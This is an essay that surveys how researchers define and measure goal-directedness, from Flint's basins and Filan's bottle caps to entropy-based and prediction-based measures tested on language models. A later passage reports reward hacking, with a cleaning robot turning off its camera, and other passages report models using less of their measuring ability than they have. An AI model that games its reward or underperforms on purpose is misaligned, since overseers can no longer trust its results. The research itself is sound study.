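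Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone pauses the program and changes the guess to 5, it still ends up at 1.41421356, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can store, but the code in the post doesn't reach the square root of 2 from all of them. It stops at 0 if the guess is changed to 0, because the slope there is zero, and it settles on −1.41421356 if the guess is changed to −3.

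A chess program passes this test easily. If somebody puts a captured knight back on the board during a game, the program looks for the best move in the new position. Billiard balls rolling on a table fail it, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

The definition also works better than the spread of outcomes for systems approaching equilibrium. Flint considers whether the universe is an optimising system, since it is moving toward maximum entropy. Nearly all arrangements of its matter are close to maximum entropy, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin. The universe is therefore an extremely weak optimiser at best. The same reasoning excludes a gas spreading through a room. Unfortunately, it also excludes the card dealer, because nearly all orders of a pack count as well shuffled.

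Flint accepts that a ball rolling into a valley meets the definition, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and still gets there after a push. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to have the ball at the bottom. Without obstacles, the spread of final positions is the same with or without the robot. With a wall across the slope, the ball alone stops at the wall, but the robot lifts it over. Flint concludes that optimisation comes in degrees, according to how many kinds of disturbance a system can overcome. *Defining optimization* also counts simple attractors as optimisers, and calls agents the more interesting class.

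Flint mentions another difference, which seems at least as useful for identifying purpose. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the valley instead, and reversing one sign in a chess program would similarly reverse its goal. No tiny change to the ball itself would send it anywhere else. This test gives sensible results for machines but works less well for a tree, because giving the tree a differently shaped leaf as its target would mean changing the DNA in all of its cells.

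### Bottle caps and livers

The bottle cap is a harder case for any definition based on results. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Filan considers defining an optimiser as a system that makes some quantity much higher than it would be without the system. A bottle cap would meet this definition because it keeps much more water in the bottle, although it is only a rigid object that somebody designed.

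Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and if a molecule gets out, the cap doesn't bring it back. The entropy criterion also excludes the cap, because the cap only prevents a rise in entropy. That counts in the criterion's favour, though the criterion would also exclude a guard who keeps a door shut.

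Filan's other example is a person's liver. Without it the person would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise the person's bank balance more. But it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising the bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that the question of which part does the optimising generally has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This avoids the problem, but people who ask whether a chess program has a purpose usually mean the program alone, not the program together with its opponent and the board.

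Filan thinks a good definition would refer to the algorithm inside the system. With a conventional chess program, we can read the code that compares positions and picks the move leading to the best one. Such a definition would let us recognise an optimiser before running it, which matters if running it might be dangerous. Filan still knew of no such definition when later reviewing the post.

### What a language model's entropy measures

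Language models make it easy to test whether low-entropy output is a sign of purpose, because the entropy can be calculated at every step. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software picks one. If a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gave them all equal probability, the entropy would be 15.6 bits per token and the text would be gibberish. If it always gave "the" a probability of 1, the entropy would be zero, but the model would be no more purposeful.

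In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested persistence by asking models to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements. They counted the measurements each model took before answering. Some of the weaker models got stuck in a loop and repeated the same request, which looked like extreme persistence, so they reported medians to keep the loops from distorting the results.

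A defender of the criterion could reply that entropy should be measured over the answers to a single question, and that a purposeful model's answers should differ between questions. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely questions, each with a different correct answer.

| Model | Entropy of answers to one question (bits) | Entropy of answers across all questions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck on one word | 0 | 0 |
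| Picks an answer from the list at random | 10 | 10 |
| Always right | 0 | 10 |
| Always gives the answer to the next question on the list | 0 | 10 |

The difference between the two columns is the mutual information between question and answer. It excludes the stuck model and the random one, but it can't distinguish the model that is always right from the one that is always systematically wrong. It also suits only tasks with a single correct answer, because a model that writes a different bedtime story each time someone asks for one has high entropy even though it is working as intended.

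Reinforcement learning provides the best evidence that lower entropy and better performance go together. To train a model on mathematics problems, developers have it attempt each problem many times, check the answers and make the successful attempts more likely. Probability therefore gathers on fewer outputs. Ganqu Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 that, unless developers take steps to prevent it, the entropy falls steeply early in training and the model then stops improving. They found that accuracy R and entropy H (using natural logarithms) roughly follow

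R = b − a e^H,

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when the entropy reaches zero. In a sense the model exchanges entropy for accuracy until it has none left. But developers respond by trying to keep the entropy up for longer, because a model that always makes the same attempt can't discover a better one. If low entropy were the aim, they would have no reason to do this.

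Shivam Agarwal and colleagues found in the same year that training a model only to lower its entropy, with no information about which answers were correct, improved its results in mathematics, physics and coding. This is about as close as anyone has come to improving a machine's performance by applying the entropy criterion directly. It probably works because a capable model is already more confident when it is right, so increasing its confidence makes it give the right answer more often. Where a model is confidently wrong, the same training would make its mistakes more consistent.

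The entropy also depends on when it is measured. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight OpenAI model navigates grids with walls, one step at a time. The model reasons in writing before each step, and after reasoning it gives its chosen step a probability close to 1. Suppose its reasoning leads to "left" in half the runs and "right" in the other half. The choice then has 1 bit of entropy across runs, although the final token has almost none in any single run.

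Arghal and colleagues calculated entropy from the frequencies of the model's steps over repeated runs. It rose on larger grids and grids with more walls, while the share of correct steps fell. The model was trying to reach the same kind of goal on every grid, so the extra entropy seems to reflect how hard the grid was, even though the result at first appears to fit the criterion.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

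If entropy alone doesn't reveal a system's goal, researchers can propose one and test how well it predicts what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea, taken from Dennett, into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Its example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at either end.

The calculation starts with a candidate goal, such as getting the cheese. An agent with that goal might be brilliant or clumsy, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything more about the agent. They then choose whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse does, and subtract the score that a uniform guess would get:

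goal-directedness = average of [log (predicted probability of the action) − log (1 / number of actions)].

If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The mouse then scores 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural-log units that MacDermott and colleagues use. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores the maximum of 1 bit.

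Comparing several mice shows how this relates to entropy.

| Mouse | Entropy of its move, once we know where the cheese is (bits) | Goal-directedness toward cheese (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1 | 0 |
| Goes toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0 | 1 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0 | 1 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 |

For a single decision like this one, goal-directedness can't exceed the maximum entropy of the move minus its actual entropy. The mouse that always goes left has the lowest possible entropy but scores zero, because assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict its move. Low entropy in the move is therefore necessary for a high score but not sufficient. This may be the most defensible part of the entropy criterion that remains. However, it applies to the agent's choices in a given situation, and the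 outcome can be as disorderly as the goal requires. A dealer who always chooses to shuffle meets the requirement even though shuffling disorders the cards.

The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 1 bit because its success rate, like that of a mouse that always finds it, would be very unlikely by accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this can give worse-than-random behaviour a negative score. Their measure doesn't change if all the utilities are doubled, and it is zero if the agent can't affect the goal.

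In one test, MacDermott and colleagues used a windy grid with a cliff along one edge, and made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four. The best strategy's score for aiming at the goal fell as the goal grew, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when a computer searched for the goal that best fitted the strategy's behaviour, because the strategy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like an attempt to reach those squares in particular.

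The measure is difficult to apply to a language model's text. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model against its own output would not be very informative. The goal has to concern something the text affects.

Everitt, who worked on that measure too, later led the block experiments, which gave the models such goals. The other problem they tried to solve is that a system may fail because it lacks the ability and not because it isn't trying. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as

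(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model's measuring skill, tested separately, should let it reach 18. If it averages 17, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gains two of the three centimetres it should be able to add over random choice.

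Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, all long since superseded, and most did not make full use of their abilities. The models estimated the heights of blocks from measurements with a typical error of 10 per cent, so averaging four would halve the error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't eliminate the shortfall. The models might have had a competing goal, since developers often train them to keep their answers short.

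Arghal and colleagues found a different kind of lapse. When a locked door blocked the way, their model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps were toward the key. On other grids, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. An agent with no interest in the key should choose each path equally often, giving an entropy of 1 bit. A 67 per cent preference gives about 0.91 bits, so the distraction lowered the entropy slightly. The model reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs with the key and 76 per cent without it, but with about a hundred runs per condition, that difference could be chance.

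They also looked inside the model, as Filan would want, and recovered a rough map of the grid from its internal activity. The map showed the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions were mostly consistent with it. Before the model reasoned, its activity also contained information about plans several steps ahead, but afterwards it mostly reflected the next step. These findings are better evidence of a goal than the orderliness of the path, because a step that is wrong on the real grid can be sensible on the model's own map.

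Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one variation on the mouse example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. The outcome has no entropy, but the mouse has done nothing to bring it about. They think MacDermott's measure may or may not exclude this case, depending on how one sets up the model. They also ask how to distinguish wanting cheese from wanting this piece of cheese, or wanting to eat it now. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, so the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

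Chess has the same complication, but a researcher can fix the opponent's program and treat it as part of the board. The objection about fine distinctions is more serious, but testing a mouse with different cheeses would still rule out many candidate goals, and a measure can be useful without identifying one goal exactly.

### More entropy as a sign of purpose

Worley expected purpose to lower entropy in outputs. Parker, Jeynes and Walker (2025) propose nearly the opposite in *A Metric for the Entropic Purpose of a System*, where a system has "entropic purpose" if it creates Shannon information. They formally define this purpose by adding up a quantity along the system's path, using a geometry in which time is a complex number. They show that the total approximately equals the amount of information the system creates, and suggest using it to assess how "alive" an AI system is or to distinguish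 people from bots online.

Measuring entropic purpose by the number of bits created gives the right answer for a language model stuck on one word, which creates no information, but it works much less well for a random-number generator. A generator that uses electrical noise creates 8 million bits per megabyte. English text has roughly 1 bit per letter, so a megabyte of it contains about a million bits. By this measure, the generator has about eight times as much purpose as a novelist who writes the same amount. A pseudo-random generator calculates its output from a short starting number. If that number has 256 bits, a megabyte of output contains at most 256 bits of information, though nobody without the number could tell the output from electrical noise.

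The preprint *A Metric for the Entropic Purpose of a System* (2024) acknowledges that noise and information are physically alike, and gives this as the reason secure communication relies on pseudo-random generators. It distinguishes the two by whether a receiver has an algorithm for decoding the string. Requiring such an algorithm would exclude most noise, but it would also require somebody to have a use for the message, and Parker and colleagues set such purposes aside to keep the measure impersonal. It is also hard to see how the measure would catch a bot whose programmer had it add random digits to its messages.

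### Does the hardware pursue the goal?

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that digital machines have no motivation of their own, whatever they output. A transistor's electrical state varies slightly all the time, but the circuit treats a wide range of states as the same 0 or 1. Small fluctuations therefore don't affect what the program does next, and large ones make it fail. In a living thing, Kiefer argues, small fluctuations feed into larger ones and help to produce its actions, so the physical tendency toward higher entropy, channelled by the body's structure, moves the animal. Kiefer compares a digital agent to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message depends only on the letters' shape, so any other source of light would do.

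The claim about circuits is sound, and it helps explain why calculating heat can't reveal what a chess program is for. The same program can run on two chips and make the same moves, even if one chip gives off ten times as much heat. But Kiefer needs a further premise, that genuine wanting requires the physical process itself to drive the behaviour. Someone who regards the torpedo as purposeful has no reason to accept that premise. Living things also suppress fluctuations when accuracy matters. For example, cells use energy to correct errors as they copy DNA. Kiefer accepts that organisms use a discrete code of this kind, but thinks it explains only a small part of their motivation.

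Kiefer also argues that the lack of real motivation explains reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In a standard example, a cleaning robot that earns rewards for seeing no mess turns off its camera. The robot has done very well if success is measured by the entropy of its camera images. But as Kiefer acknowledges, people do similar things with drugs, so reward hacking alone can't show that a system wants nothing. Kiefer answers that people can also come to reject such rewards and change their habits, while a digital agent has no basis for changing the rules its program is built on.

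Kiefer suggests in a footnote that replacing software random numbers with a hardware generator would be a first step toward the right kind of machine. A language model connected to such a generator would pick its words using physical noise. Its text would have the same statistics as before, so readers couldn't detect the change, and it is hard to believe that the model would want anything it hadn't wanted before. Kiefer could agree, since the variability in living things runs through the whole system and not just one component. A fairer test would be a computer whose basic circuits used noise throughout, and engineers have begun to build small ones.
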